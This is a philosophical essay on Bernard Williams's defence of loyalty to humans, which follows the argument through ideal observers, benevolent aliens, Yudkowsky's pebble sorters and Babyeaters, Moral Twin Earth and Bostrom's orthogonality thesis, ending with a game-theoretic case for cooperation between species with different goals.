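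## Williams's alien visitors and the defence of human loyalty

In *The Human Prejudice*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams argues that we can favour humans because they are human without claiming any special place in the universe. Most parents would ease a teething baby's pain without a theory about the subject of a whole life. If asked why the baby mattered, they might simply say that it was a human being, and Williams thought this was a perfectly good reason. He tests this loyalty to humans by imagining that wise and kindly aliens arrive and conclude that things would go better if we changed or disappeared.

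### Important to us

Williams begins with the old belief that humans have a definite importance in the scheme of things. Renaissance writers who followed Petrarch thought this importance was high because humans were splendid. Martin Luther thought humans were wretched, but that their fall was still a central concern of God's. People who look at the night sky and decide that humanity is trivial hold another version, on which our importance is real but tiny. (The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who weighed 240 pounds, remarked that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did some of his friends.)

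Williams thinks this last group confuses failing a test of cosmic significance with there being no such test. Someone out for a jog has not lost a race, because there is no race. If there is no cosmic point of view, humans are neither important nor unimportant from it, but they can still be important from their own. The farmer who mends Hugh's record player need only think that humans matter more to humans. This is relative species preference, and Williams says critics wrongly assume that anyone who favours humans must hold the absolute version.

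*The Human Prejudice*, the University of Oregon's announcement of the lecture on which the essay is based, quotes Williams as saying that his opponents try "to project human attitudes onto the universe". But *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, questions whether they need to. Someone who thinks that an animal's pain matters as much as a human's can also speak from a human point of view. The absence of a cosmic viewpoint is therefore a problem for absolute species preference, but it does not favour loyalty to humans over equal concern for animals.

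It does not refute moral realism either. Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) defends Williams and quotes a reply by the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who thinks that the badness of suffering gives us reasons even if there is no supernatural being or cosmic order. A realist can believe that agony is bad without believing that it matters to the universe, just as seven can be prime without mattering to the universe. To rule out this view, Williams needs his separate argument about what reasons are.

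### "It's a human being"

A preference that makes no claim about the universe may still be a prejudice if nobody can give a reason for it. Critics say that "she's one of us" is no better than "he's white". Williams replies that few racists have thought skin colour was reason enough on its own. They either discriminated without saying why or, when challenged, made false claims about their victims' intelligence and character. By contrast, people speak openly of human rights without giving any further reason why being human matters. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how rational they are.

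Williams also doubts that further reasons for favouring humans would help. Only humans have literature and highly articulated languages, but it is hard to see what this has to do with eating pigs or spraying insects. Nobody has shown that a world where culture flourishes is better, from no particular point of view, than one with a great diversity of insects, which is at least as spectacular.

Savulescu objects that these differences between racism and human loyalty are accidental. A racist could say "because he's white" and stop there, while someone who favours humans could invent a bad justification, such as that only humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work in real life and did not claim to have shown that human loyalty is not a prejudice. That reading is fair, and Williams's description explains why refuting claims about human intelligence rarely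 changes how people treat pigs. But a racist who gave no reasons would be no better than one who gave bad reasons, so Savulescu is right that a preference doesn't become acceptable by needing no support.

Another difference is that oppressed people can speak for themselves. A white man who thinks the only question about women or people of colour is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because he leaves them out of the discussion. Williams says that with other animals, how we should treat them is the only possible question, since they can't ask for a justification or understand one. This identifies a wrong that racists commit and farmers do not. But some severely disabled humans will also always need others to speak for them, and few people think their pain counts for less for that reason.

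### Reasons and what we care about

Singer thinks killing a person is more serious because persons are rational and aware of themselves as existing over time, and he would judge each individual by these capacities. Williams asks critics like Singer why these capacities matter if being human does not. If they matter because we admire them and hate to see them frustrated, we can say something similar about being human. If they matter because the world is simply better for containing rational beings, that again assumes a kind of absolute importance. Grau concludes that a personist's values have no firmer foundation than anyone else's.

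The teaching notes object that culture is a reason in a way that being human is not, because we can apply it to animals too. If we discovered that a group of whales had a rich culture, we could value them more for it, whereas "because it's human" could never count in a whale's favour. We do learn more about what someone values from reasons that apply more widely. But a reason can apply to many species without being morally important, as "because it has an even number of legs" does, so the personist still has to explain why culture matters.

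In his theory of internal reasons, Williams held that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what already motivates them. Suppose the farmer sees Pete limping but doesn't want to call the vet because he thinks Pete has a sprain. If Pete has an infection and the farmer cares about his pigs, the farmer already has a reason to call, since he would want to if he knew the facts. A farmer who did not care about pigs, money, the law or his reputation might have no such reason, however ill Pete was. An external reason would apply even to that farmer, but Williams thought nobody could make sense of such a reason.

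Savulescu complains that, on this theory, parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care. Grau calls this a caricature. Williams included loyalties, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation among our motivations, and he accepted that imagination could change them. An indifferent father might come to care by imagining how a neglected child feels. But if no sound deliberation could bring him to care, Williams would have to accept that he had no reason to feed his child. We could call him cruel and take the child away, but we could not truthfully say that he was ignoring a reason he had.

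Many philosophers find this unacceptable. In *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, Singer tells Walker about Derek Parfit's view that without objective moral truths, we would have no reason to do anything. That seems too strong, since a thirsty man appears to have a reason to drink whether or not morality is objective. But the case of the father shows why someone might want more than Williams offers.

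The theory that reasons are internal helps to explain why "it's a human being" can be justification enough for most of us, since our concern for humans is at least as basic as anything we might cite to support it. On the same theory, if Singer has deliberated soundly and cares about suffering wherever it occurs, but not about species, he may have no reason to favour humans as such, and Williams cannot accuse him of overlooking one. As Grau observes, a defender of human loyalty doesn't have to show that all reasons are internal, because external reasons, if there are any, might include a reason for humans to care specially about humanity.

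### An observer who knows everything

People who distrust their own point of view sometimes ask what a better judge would think. According to ideal observer theory, which David Hume and Adam Smith held in early forms, an act is right if such a judge would approve of it. Roderick Firth gave the best-known modern version in 1952. As EPFL, the Swiss technical university, summarises it in an online entry, Firth's observer has these characteristics:

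- It knows every non-moral fact. If it also had to know the moral facts, the definition would be circular.
- It is omnipercipient, which roughly means that it can vividly imagine everything it knows.
- It is disinterested and dispassionate, so neither a personal stake nor a strong emotion sways it.
- It is consistent.
- It is normal in all other respects.

Firth presumably meant normal for a human, since an observer with no ordinary feelings would have nothing to react with. But most normal humans favour their own species. A disinterested observer would not favour itself or its friends, but a general concern for humans is not obviously a personal interest. The observer might therefore approve of mending Hugh's record player because Hugh is human, and on this theory its approval would make the choice right.

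We could require the observer to be impartial between species, but that definition would assume Singer's conclusion. We could instead let it be a normal member of any intelligent species. Darwin's bee, with complete knowledge and no stake in the outcome, might then approve of killing the drones, and the theory would give different answers for different species. The observer is supposed to correct human attitudes, but its verdict depends on which of those attitudes we let it keep.

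Williams attacks the utilitarian version, in which the observer is benevolent and takes on all suffering equally. On this view, we already think suffering is bad, but we care less about it when the victim is a foreigner or a pig. We can correct this bias by asking what the observer would want.

Williams objects that it is unclear how the observer's wishes should guide us. Much of the suffering on Earth comes from animals hurting other animals, so the observer would presumably want us to stop lions from hunting gazelles if we could. Utilitarians usually answer that this would be an inefficient use of our time. Williams thinks this answer misses the point, because there is "something altogether crazy" about the idea itself. But the philosopher Jeff McMahan, whom Grau quotes, is inclined to accept that we have reason to want all carnivorous species to become extinct. The objection is persuasive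 only if we share Williams's reaction to the idea.

Williams's main objection is that utilitarians have not imagined what the observer would go through. If every creature's suffering were as vivid to us as our own, even for a few seconds, the experience would be "an ultimate horror, an unendurable nightmare". He says that if we then acted on what we had felt, we would annihilate the planet, and any other planet with as much suffering.

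Singer and Savulescu both reply that Williams counts suffering but leaves out happiness. Williams's observer fits the view of a negative utilitarian, who wants only to minimise suffering, but Singer has always counted pleasures and satisfactions as well. He says only an extreme pessimist would think that an observer who considered both suffering and happiness would want to destroy the world.

Grau answers that Williams chose the simplest observer on purpose and that his point applies to the others too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small world contains 60 units of suffering and 100 of happiness. Singer would subtract the suffering from the happiness and keep the world. But a mind that felt everything in it would feel the agony and the joy together, rather than a mild 40 units of happiness, and Grau thinks the joy would be little consolation. He compares this to a scene in *The Brothers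 Karamazov* in which Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would create a world where everyone ends up happy if he first had to torture one small child to death. Alyosha says no. Grau admits that refusing to create a world is different from destroying one that exists.

I think Grau explains why the reply about happiness does not fully meet the objection. But the nightmare in the objection comes from putting every pain into a single mind, and no such mind exists. As Korsgaard said of the two horses, nobody feels the total. A vet can find out which horse is in more pain without feeling any of it, and utilitarians could imagine an observer who knows about all suffering without undergoing it. However, they wanted the observer to make distant pain matter to us as our own does, and knowledge alone may not do that, since someone could read a complete list of the world's pains and remain indifferent.

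Williams thinks that our inability to care equally about all suffering is "a condition of our existence and our sanity". Savulescu also objects that Singer tries to care about all suffering, however imperfectly, and is still able to live. Grau replies that accepting a duty to care equally is different from actually doing so. Williams still thinks we have reason to extend our sympathies to animals, and he points out that the word "humane" covers kindness to them as well as to people. In his view this concern is part of human life, and we don't need an outside judge to authorise it.

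### Visitors who mean well

Even if there is no ideal observer, other intelligent beings might exist and we might respect their opinion of us, so Williams turns to science fiction. He treats aliens who want to kill us, like the exploiting Gorgons, as an easy case, because we would defend ourselves. His own visitors are harder to refuse. Some are kind but unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seethe with what seem to be worms, and they want to live very close to us. Others look pleasant enough and are better than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that such societies become unstable when species assert themselves or keep too much cultural independence, so they offer to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

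Humans would probably divide into collaborators, who accept the offer, and resisters, who organise under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams argues roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the correct moral principles are ones that any rational and reflective agent could share.
2. These principles might only tell us to leave one another alone. But if humans and aliens are to live together, the aliens may know from experience that tolerating our prejudices leads to injustice. The collaborators should then agree to give them up.
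3. The aliens might also conclude that nobody can reform us and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone.
4. Collaborators who resisted that conclusion could not be sure that their reluctance was not one more self-serving prejudice.

Williams claims that people who try to transcend every human attachment could end up with nothing to say against wise aliens who decided to remove us. He thinks the only question left at that point is which side you are on. He does not claim that wise aliens would make that decision.

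In the reply that Grau quotes, Singer says he would reject tribal instinct and answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing us. But if that were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he would accept it.

Savulescu thinks a human could justifiably resist being killed for the sake of a better world, because self-interest can give us reasons that compete with morality. Grau objects that this doesn't answer Williams's question, which was whether a universal morality could justify resistance. Savulescu also treats moral status as a matter of degree, and says that on his view "smarter people DO have more of a right to live". Unlike Steinbock's threshold, this would give much cleverer aliens a stronger claim to life than ours. He even suggests we might have reason to create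 vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line.

Williams's argument is weaker against other universal moralities. Kant's principles also apply to every rational being, but they would forbid the aliens from killing Hugh for the greater good, because he is an end in himself. A Kantian could therefore join the resistance without feeling loyalty to the human species, and could object in terms the aliens might accept. The uncertainty in the last step also applies to both sides. A human who cannot rule out prejudice in her own reluctance cannot rule it out in the aliens either, and she has good reason to delay something that nobody could undo.

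To see what human loyalty adds, we have to imagine aliens who respect everyone's rights. They do not force anyone to change, but they show each of us, truthfully, that our descendants would be happier without human music, jokes and family life. They would not wrong us by offering this change. Someone might still refuse because she wanted there to be people who lived in recognisably human ways. Singer would have to call her refusal a mistake if the change made everyone better off, but I think many people would immediately understand it.

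### Loyalty and injustice

Williams compares the resisters to an ethnic or cultural group defending itself against a group that wants to absorb it. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to humans, just as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. He thinks loyalty to humans is an ethical concept we already have and use whenever we help people because they are human. We rarely need to spell it out, because no other species on Earth can reflect on its species membership and treat it as a reason for acting, but the aliens' arrival would make it explicit.

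The comparison explains why resistance makes sense, but Williams acknowledges that lies, coercive rhetoric and violence often accompany loyalty to a group. He also observes that many people approve of such loyalty, up to a point, in subordinate groups and oppose it in dominant ones, though he does not try to explain why.

One plausible explanation is that weaker groups mostly use loyalty to protect themselves, whereas stronger groups can use it to excuse what they do to others. If so, Williams has chosen the most favourable case for human loyalty, because humans would be weaker than the aliens but are far stronger than farm animals. A man may be right to defend the Basque language against people who want to abolish it, but this would not entitle him to mistreat his Spanish employees. Similarly, the right to resist the aliens would not entitle the farmer to ignore Pete. Williams accepts part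 of this, since he says critics of speciesism often have a point about particular policies.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu make the worry more precise in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (2016). Suppose two strangers are drowning on one side of a pier and your brother is drowning on the other. Many people think you may save your brother. But if the person drowning alone is a stranger of your own race, and the other two are of a different race, his race does not justify choosing him. Belonging to the same group is therefore not enough to justify partiality, and a defender of human loyalty has to explain why it is more like loyalty to a brother than to a race.

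One answer comes from the philosopher John Cottingham, who thinks partiality is justified when any plausible plan for human flourishing would include it. This test would justify family love but not racial favouritism, because societies do better without racism. However, it makes the wrongness of racism depend on its results, so if a society somehow flourished by practising racial discrimination, that discrimination might pass the test.

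Pugh and colleagues suggest that humans share a history only with one another, in which they developed language and the other capacities that separate them from animals. You might value this history as a family values an old dining table where it has had many memorable conversations, even if a better table is available. But ethnic groups have shared histories too, sometimes much closer ones. A racist could appeal to his people's history in the same way, so we would still need to know which histories justify partiality, and how much. Pugh and colleagues present their account as a sketch and admit that, if it fails, partiality for humanity may be no better than racism.

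They also use burning buildings to test how strong such loyalty could be:

| Who is in danger | What Pugh and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|
| A permanently unconscious human, and a benevolent alien who is a person | You should save the alien |
| A human who is a person, and a benevolent alien who is a person | You may save the human |

On this view, loyalty to humans can settle a choice between two persons, but it comes second to what we owe to persons as such. McMahan doubts that species membership matters at all, and says that if it did, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for humans. So if one human and two aliens were in the building, we should probably save the aliens, whereas many of us would save a brother before two strangers.

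Williams's rescuers asked only whether the people inside were human, which suggests a stronger loyalty. Pugh and colleagues reply that we would be much less ready to mobilise every resource if we knew everyone inside was permanently unconscious. Kahane's own study with Caviola suggests that not everyone would agree, although it compared such humans with animals, not with intelligent aliens.

### Who counts as human

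Savulescu thinks any loyalty to our species is arbitrary, because a species is only a group of organisms with a certain genetic structure or the ability to interbreed. He asks us to imagine discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. They have always lived among us, and nobody could tell. Most of us probably would not care much, and he concludes that species cannot be what matters to us.

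Grau draws a different conclusion. He thinks we would go on regarding our silicon neighbours as human, so the example shows only that the biologist's concept of a species is not the one we use in moral life. We use an everyday concept that existed long before anyone knew about genes. Grau quotes the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who says that our conception of humankind grows out of how we respond to one another and "takes little notice of the scientific criterion". *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone, 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau notes that Patrone too thinks Williams meant more than a biological category.

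This concept can be narrower than the biological one as well as wider. Williams thinks someone can believe that every human being has a right to life without believing that a human embryo has one, because an embryo may not yet be a human being. He recalls the philosopher Jonathan Glover's remark that a man promised a chicken dinner could complain if he got an omelette made of fertilised eggs.

Cora Diamond looks for the everyday concept in what people do. For example, we do not eat our dead, even when they died in an accident and the meat would be safe to eat. A corpse can neither reason nor suffer, so neither capacity explains the practice. Savulescu points to other practices, such as removing feeding tubes from people with severe brain damage, which he thinks show that we value persons rather than humans. Grau doubts that removing a tube means we do not value the patient's life, and we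 would still be horrified if the hospital served the patient as food.

McMahan, who thinks that how we treat individuals should depend on their own characteristics, accepts that he would find it hard to justify the different ways we treat human and animal bodies. He asks whether this is a problem for his theory or for our practices. Diamond's example supports Jaquet's claim that our concern for humans is not simply concern for rationality, but it does not settle McMahan's question.

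The everyday concept of a human being is less arbitrary than a genetic code, but if our responses determine whom we see as fully human, people who respond coldly to strangers may see them as less than human, as many slave owners did. Gaita and Diamond need to explain why the slave owners were wrong about who was human. They could say that the owners ignored how plainly the slaves loved, grieved and hoped, just as the owners themselves did. I find this convincing, but it relies on what the slaves could feel, and a pig can also be frightened or miss its young.

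Another difficulty is that if the silicon neighbours count as human because they share our lives, aliens who lived among us for centuries might come to count as human too. Human loyalty would then be loyalty to those who share our way of life, and biological species would matter only because it usually determines who they are.

Special concern for humans also doesn't have to make us contemptuous of everyone else. *Slandering Speciesism* points out that people have long imagined other species as their moral equals, such as the customers in the *Star Wars* cantina. It argues that people have thought being human was sufficient for our moral status, but never necessary. On this view, a baby has that status because it is human, and a visitor from another planet could have it on other grounds, such as being able to reason with us.

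### What the aliens could accept

Suppose the resisters tell the aliens that humans deserve to survive because they are human. Williams has given up the idea of absolute importance, which would have obliged the aliens to agree. A preference for one's own species gives the aliens no reason to favour humans, since it lets them side with other aliens.

These aliens want to reduce injustice everywhere, not to benefit their own kind, and they may consider loyalty to a species a bad habit they have outgrown. Our loyalty to humanity would not help us in that case. The aliens would take our attachment into account, because losing what we love would make us unhappy, but they would weigh it against everything else. If they could remove the attachment painlessly, they might not have to give it much weight.

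The result is the same if reasons are internal. The aliens then have a reason to spare us only if something they already care about could lead them to do so. Since they are benevolent, we could argue, for example, that they have overestimated how dangerous we are, that we can reform ourselves, or that it is unjust to kill children for what their descendants might do. These arguments might work, but none depends on our being human, so they would protect any other species in our position just as well.

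We could also ask the aliens to remember belonging to a people and wanting it to continue. They might then completely understand our resistance, and even agree that they would resist too in our place. But like Godfrey-Smith's two thieves, they could understand our plan without gaining any reason to help us.

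## Reflective minds with alien goals

Williams's aliens cared about injustice, so humans who wanted to survive could at least argue with them. Other imagined agents share no values with us that we could appeal to. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to torture people for fun. This Caligula knows all the facts, his aims are perfectly consistent, and no amount of reflection would change them.

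Sharon Street uses this ideally coherent Caligula to test her own theory, on which an agent's reasons depend on what he values. If nothing Caligula values counts against torture, he has no reason to stop. Street accepts this conclusion and holds that we can hate what he does and lock him up, even though he has not overlooked anything. Derek Parfit disagreed. He thought that if an act would cause agony, that fact is a reason against it, and anyone unmoved by it is failing to respond to a reason, however well his aims fit together.

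David Hume said it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure was counting blades of grass. Street thinks we should picture people like this in detail before we call them irrational, because anyone who really had these aims, without inner conflict, would be very unlike the humans we know. She tried this with Parfit's example of a man who does not care about any agony he will suffer on a future Tuesday.

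*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes two versions of the man Street considers. In the first, his indifference ends when Tuesday begins. On Monday he books an agonising operation for the next day to avoid a lesser pain on Wednesday, and at midnight he is horrified and tries to cancel it. He resembles several people who share a body and mistreat one of them. In the second version, whom Street calls Indy, he remains indifferent throughout Tuesday. A strange evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle, and on Tuesdays he feels pain with the detachment of a monk on hot coals. If he does not really suffer on Tuesdays, scheduling his pains for then is quite sensible.

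The objection is that Indy cares about how pain feels, not about which day it falls on. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. A better test is a man who minds pain equally all week but disregards future pain on Tuesdays just because they are Tuesdays. Suppose Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, and a machine will make him believe that the Tuesday is a Wednesday, so that the pain feels as bad as ever. A man who was truly indifferent to Tuesdays would choose the intense suffering, so if Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to them. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

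This is a good objection to Street's claim that the oddity disappears once we fill in the details. She could still reply that the man seems mad to us because we all descend from creatures that minded agony whatever the day, and deny that he is missing a reason. But then she is asking us to distrust one of our firmest convictions. Subjectivism is the view that our reasons depend on our own desires or attitudes. Shemmer's *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* reports that Parfit thought one of the view's main weaknesses was its failure to account for our intuitions about future reasons. If the man will have a reason on Tuesday to stop the pain, it seems he should have a reason on Monday to prevent it.

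Even if Parfit is right that it is irrational not to care about one's own pain on future Tuesdays, Caligula can agree with him, because he cares about his own pain every day. To show that Caligula is mistaken in wanting others to suffer, Parfit needs the further claim that other people's agony gives Caligula reasons too.

### Correct heaps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, imagined a species that, unlike Caligula, has no interest in suffering. The creatures in his parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) think the most important thing in the world is to make heaps of the correct size and scatter the incorrect ones. To them, the only good reason to eat, mate or trade is to sort more pebbles.

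None of them can explain what makes a heap correct, but they agree that heaps of 23 and 29 are correct and that a heap of 8 is absurd. They have disagreed about larger heaps. An ancient leader called Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and educated people took centuries to reject his view. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher from the country that built these heaps put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, which persuaded even that country to stop building them.

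Readers can work out, though the sorters cannot, that a correct heap contains a prime number of pebbles. Biko was wrong because 91 is 7 × 13, and the philosopher's two heaps amounted to a proof that a heap of 1,957 is incorrect, because 1,957 is 19 × 103.

The sorters also disagree about metaethics. Heap Relativists say that only fashion makes 91 incorrect. They are mistaken, because 91 would not be prime whatever anybody thought. Most other sorters believe that a sufficiently intelligent machine would immediately recognise the correct heaps and would therefore build them. They point out that advanced civilisations agree about heaps that divided their ancestors, while the sorters' nearest animal relatives make only heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally an incorrect 9, and fish make none.

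The sorters are half right about the machine. As one reader commented, a very intelligent machine would easily see that they were talking about prime numbers. But this would not make it want prime heaps. Humans have known about primes for more than two thousand years, and we don't think it is wrong to make a pile of eight stones.

A fact can therefore be as objective as any in mathematics and matter more than anything else to one reflective species, while another species understands it and does not care. Likewise, a sorter could learn exactly what a burn feels like to Hugh and care about it no more than we care about the number of stones in a pile.

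### What "right" refers to

Yudkowsky thinks our word "right" works much as "correct" does for the sorters. In *The Meaning of Right*, he considers how it feels from the inside to wonder whether an act is right. People who wonder this are asking a very complicated question about things like life, happiness, fairness and freedom, and about how to weigh them once all the facts and arguments are in. They are not asking about their own minds, just as someone who runs into a burning house to save a child is thinking about the child and not about her attitude to children.

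On this theory, "right" names whatever answers that question and keeps that meaning even if people change. If everyone swallowed a pill that made them enjoy killing, Yudkowsky would say that killing had not become right and that people had stopped caring what was right. Similarly, a pill that made the sorters love heaps of eight would not make eight prime. The theory also allows for moral error, since we may be as wrong about some moral question as Biko was about 91.

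When a sorter calls a heap of thirteen pebbles "correct", the word is best translated as "prime". The sorter is telling the truth, and so is a human who says that nobody has a duty to sort pebbles, because they are answering different questions.

Yudkowsky can therefore say that if men who had evolved like lions killed their stepchildren, the killings would be wrong and the men would not care. Street, though, had to allow that such men might be making no mistake. Both would still agree that there may be no argument that would persuade the men to stop.

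### Babyeaters and Superhappies

Humans could live peacefully beside the sorters, at least while there were enough pebbles. In *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a short novel that Yudkowsky wrote partly to illustrate his metaethics, three species find one another's values unbearable.

In the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the crew of a human starship meets the Babyeaters, crystalline aliens who eat most of their own children. The ship's psychologist explains that the aliens' ancestors had hundreds of young each season and kept them in a shared pen, where there was never enough food for all. Each parent did best by adding more of its own young, but the tribe did better if the adults ate most of the young early and fed the rest well. Tribes therefore punished any parent who hid a child or tried to spare one. The emotions behind this rule later came to support honour, friendship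 and loyalty as well. The Babyeaters' word for "good" literally means "to eat children", and they write "wrong" with the same symbol as "mercy".

The children can talk, and they scream as the adults eat them. Their parents love them and believe that overcoming this love makes the sacrifice noble. The aliens developed technology that could prevent the extra births but chose not to use it. Nearly all the aliens in their science fiction eat their young, and the few that do not are usually monsters.

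One officer asks whether humans could convince the Babyeaters that they are wrong, but it is hard to see how. The Babyeaters understand science and probability, and they stopped fighting wars once they accepted that a large group could make an honest mistake. (In their last war, those who accepted science killed everyone who did not.) They also have no false beliefs about what happens to the children that humans could correct.

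The third species, the Superhappies, is much more advanced than either of the others and cannot tolerate suffering. They are shocked that humans let their own children feel pain. In *Three Worlds Decide*, they propose that all three species change:

- The Babyeaters would eat their young only before they became self-aware.
- Humans and Babyeaters would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles.
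- The Superhappies would learn to make art that humans enjoy, acquire a sense of humour and take pleasure in more complex things.
- To compensate the Babyeaters, humans and Superhappies would also have extra infants and eat most of them before they became self-aware.

The human commander sees that the Superhappies' offer is more generous than anything his own side had planned. The crew's best idea was to sterilise the adult Babyeaters and alter their children, and they hadn't thought of compensating them. But another officer says the Superhappies want to turn humans into something inhuman, and the crew considers blowing up a star to keep them away.

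The Superhappies are impartial between the three species' values, whereas Singer is impartial between interests. A Babyeater child has an interest in not being eaten, whatever the adults value. Singer would give that interest full weight and see no reason to compensate the adults by eating infants elsewhere. The children's screams also show that Babyeaters do not all agree, so an outsider who defended the children would not simply be imposing human values on the whole species.

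### Moral Twin Earth

If Yudkowsky is right, a human who says "eating children is wrong" does not contradict a Babyeater who says the opposite in its own language. That is hard to believe, and in 1991 the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a similar case against naturalist theories of ethics. They adapted Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. When its people say "water is not H₂O", they are right and do not contradict us, because their word "water" refers to XYZ.

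On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to praise, to blame and to decide how to act. But suppose the property governing our use of "right" is how much good an act does, while the property governing theirs is whether the act respects certain duties. Twin Earthers may also feel guilt more easily than we do and sympathy less easily. If moral words worked like "water", our "right" and theirs would refer to those different properties. An Earthling who said it was right to kill one person to save five could not then disagree with a Twin Earther who said it was wrong. Horgan and Timmons think the two plainly would disagree, and conclude that moral words do not work like "water".

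The objection is weak in the case of the sorters, because "prime" seems a fair translation of their word. It is stronger in the case of the Babyeaters, who associate "good" with honour, self-sacrifice and the punishment of traitors. Most readers would say the Babyeaters have a morality and that it is horrible.

Yudkowsky can reply that two people can be in conflict even if neither has said anything false. If a human wants a child to live and a Babyeater wants to eat it, only one can succeed, even if they agree on how to translate each other's moral words. Expressivists think that moral disagreement always consists of opposed attitudes like these, so Moral Twin Earth is not a problem for them. His reply explains why the human and the Babyeater would fight. But people who are appalled by the Babyeaters usually also think that they have got something wrong, and on Yudkowsky's theory the Babyeaters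 have only failed to care about what we call right.

### Relativism and chauvinism

Some critics therefore suspect that the theory is relativism under another name. A relativist would say that "eating children is good" is true relative to Babyeater standards. Yudkowsky would say that it is false, and would be false even if no human had ever lived, and that Babyeaters who say it speak truly only because they mean something else by "good". The two theories differ about what moral sentences mean, but they have much the same consequences for whether one species would accept the other's values. On both, each species judges by a standard that comes from its own history, and could understand the other's standard perfectly without having any reason to adopt it.

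Other critics ask why "right" should refer to the human standard at all. In a discussion under Peter Watts's *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, one participant argues that we cannot call the Babyeaters "simply wrong" unless we take human standards as the norm. Yudkowsky answers that he wants to save the child for the child's sake, not because humans think it is right. That fairly describes how moral reasoning feels to us, but a Babyeater could just as sincerely say the same about eating children.

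However, a standard that comes from humans need not favour humans. Suppose human moral reasoning, carried through to the end, leads to Singer's conclusion. Yudkowsky's theory then implies that Pete's interest in mud deserves the same weight as Hugh's equal interest in Chopin, and that the farmer who puts Hugh first is as mistaken as Biko. If the reasoning leads to Williams's conclusion instead, the farmer is not mistaken. The theory does not favour either conclusion, so it is not speciesist, even though it defines "right" by the way one species reasons.

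It does assume that human moral reasoning leads to a single answer. Singer and Steinbock are both careful philosophers, and they disagree about whether human suffering counts for more. If they would still disagree after learning every fact and hearing every argument, the word "right" might refer to different things when each of them uses it, and they would be talking past each other as a human and a sorter do. Humans share an evolutionary history, which makes it more likely that their basic standards agree, but nobody has shown that they do.

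### Intelligence and final goals

The sorters illustrate the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He says "almost" because a very simple mind could not have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a mind whose goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

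The thesis is about what is possible, so it could be true even if strange goals are rare. Natural selection would give nearly any animal an aversion to injury, and people who build machines usually try to give them useful goals.

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* grants that the thesis may be correct but argues that it isn't obvious, using the example of the man who ignores future Tuesdays. If his indifference is a failure of reason, we might expect better reasoners to be less prone to such failures. A superb reasoner might then lose interest in prime heaps too. Bostrom used the same example to support the thesis. Even if Parfit is right that the man is irrational, he could be brilliant at planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence.

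Bostrom's reply is correct, but it defends the thesis by narrowing it. A brilliant planner may never ask what it ought to want. If an agent did ask, whether it came to share our values would depend partly on whether moral truths exist independently of anyone's attitudes, and partly on whether believing an act is right necessarily brings some motivation to do it.

| | Moral belief must motivate | Moral belief need not motivate |
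|---|---|---|
| Realism | Convergence follows only if every reflective agent can find the moral truth, and agents act alike only if this motivation outweighs their other aims | Convergence in action does not follow: agents might agree about what is right, and some might not care |
| Anti-realism | Convergence does not follow unless the agents already value similar things, or being an agent commits them all to the same values | Convergence does not follow: any agreement in belief or action comes from similar histories or needs |

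Realism alone therefore does not lead to convergence, even if moral beliefs motivate those who hold them. The visitor from another planet might be unable to reason about morality, or its moral beliefs might motivate it only a little. A sorter that slightly wanted to help Pete but overwhelmingly wanted to sort pebbles would keep sorting.

Kant's argument from rational agency is the exception in the lower left cell. If it works, then whatever else sorters and Babyeaters want, they are committed to respecting rational beings, though most Babyeaters might reply that their children are not yet rational.

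### Do shared problems lead to shared values?

Even if metaethics does not guarantee convergence, different species may face similar problems and solve them in similar ways. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's *The Bedrock of Morality*, one commenter claims that human morality approximates mathematical truths about well-being and cooperation, much as our counting approximates truths about numbers. The commenter argues that a creature that cares most about prime heaps is not doing morality, just as a creature that recited "one, two, seventeen, six" while watching sheep enter a fold would not be counting. Unlike prime heaps, which are useful only to agents that want them, cooperation helps agents achieve almost any goal.

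Game theory, the mathematical study of how agents' choices affect one another, supports part of this argument. Suppose one species collects heaps with a prime number of pebbles, another collects heaps with a square number, and the two trade pebbles. At each meeting, each side can trade honestly or try to rob the other. If both trade honestly, each gains 3 units. If one robs an honest partner, the robber gains 5 and the victim gains nothing. If both try robbery, each gains 1. In a single meeting, each side therefore gains more by attempting robbery, whatever the other does.

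But suppose that after each meeting there is a probability *w* of another one, and that a species that has been robbed never trades honestly again. Trading honestly is then worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1 − *w*). Robbing the other side at the first meeting is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Honesty does at least as well when *w* is one half or more. Two species with completely different goals could therefore both have good reason to keep their word.

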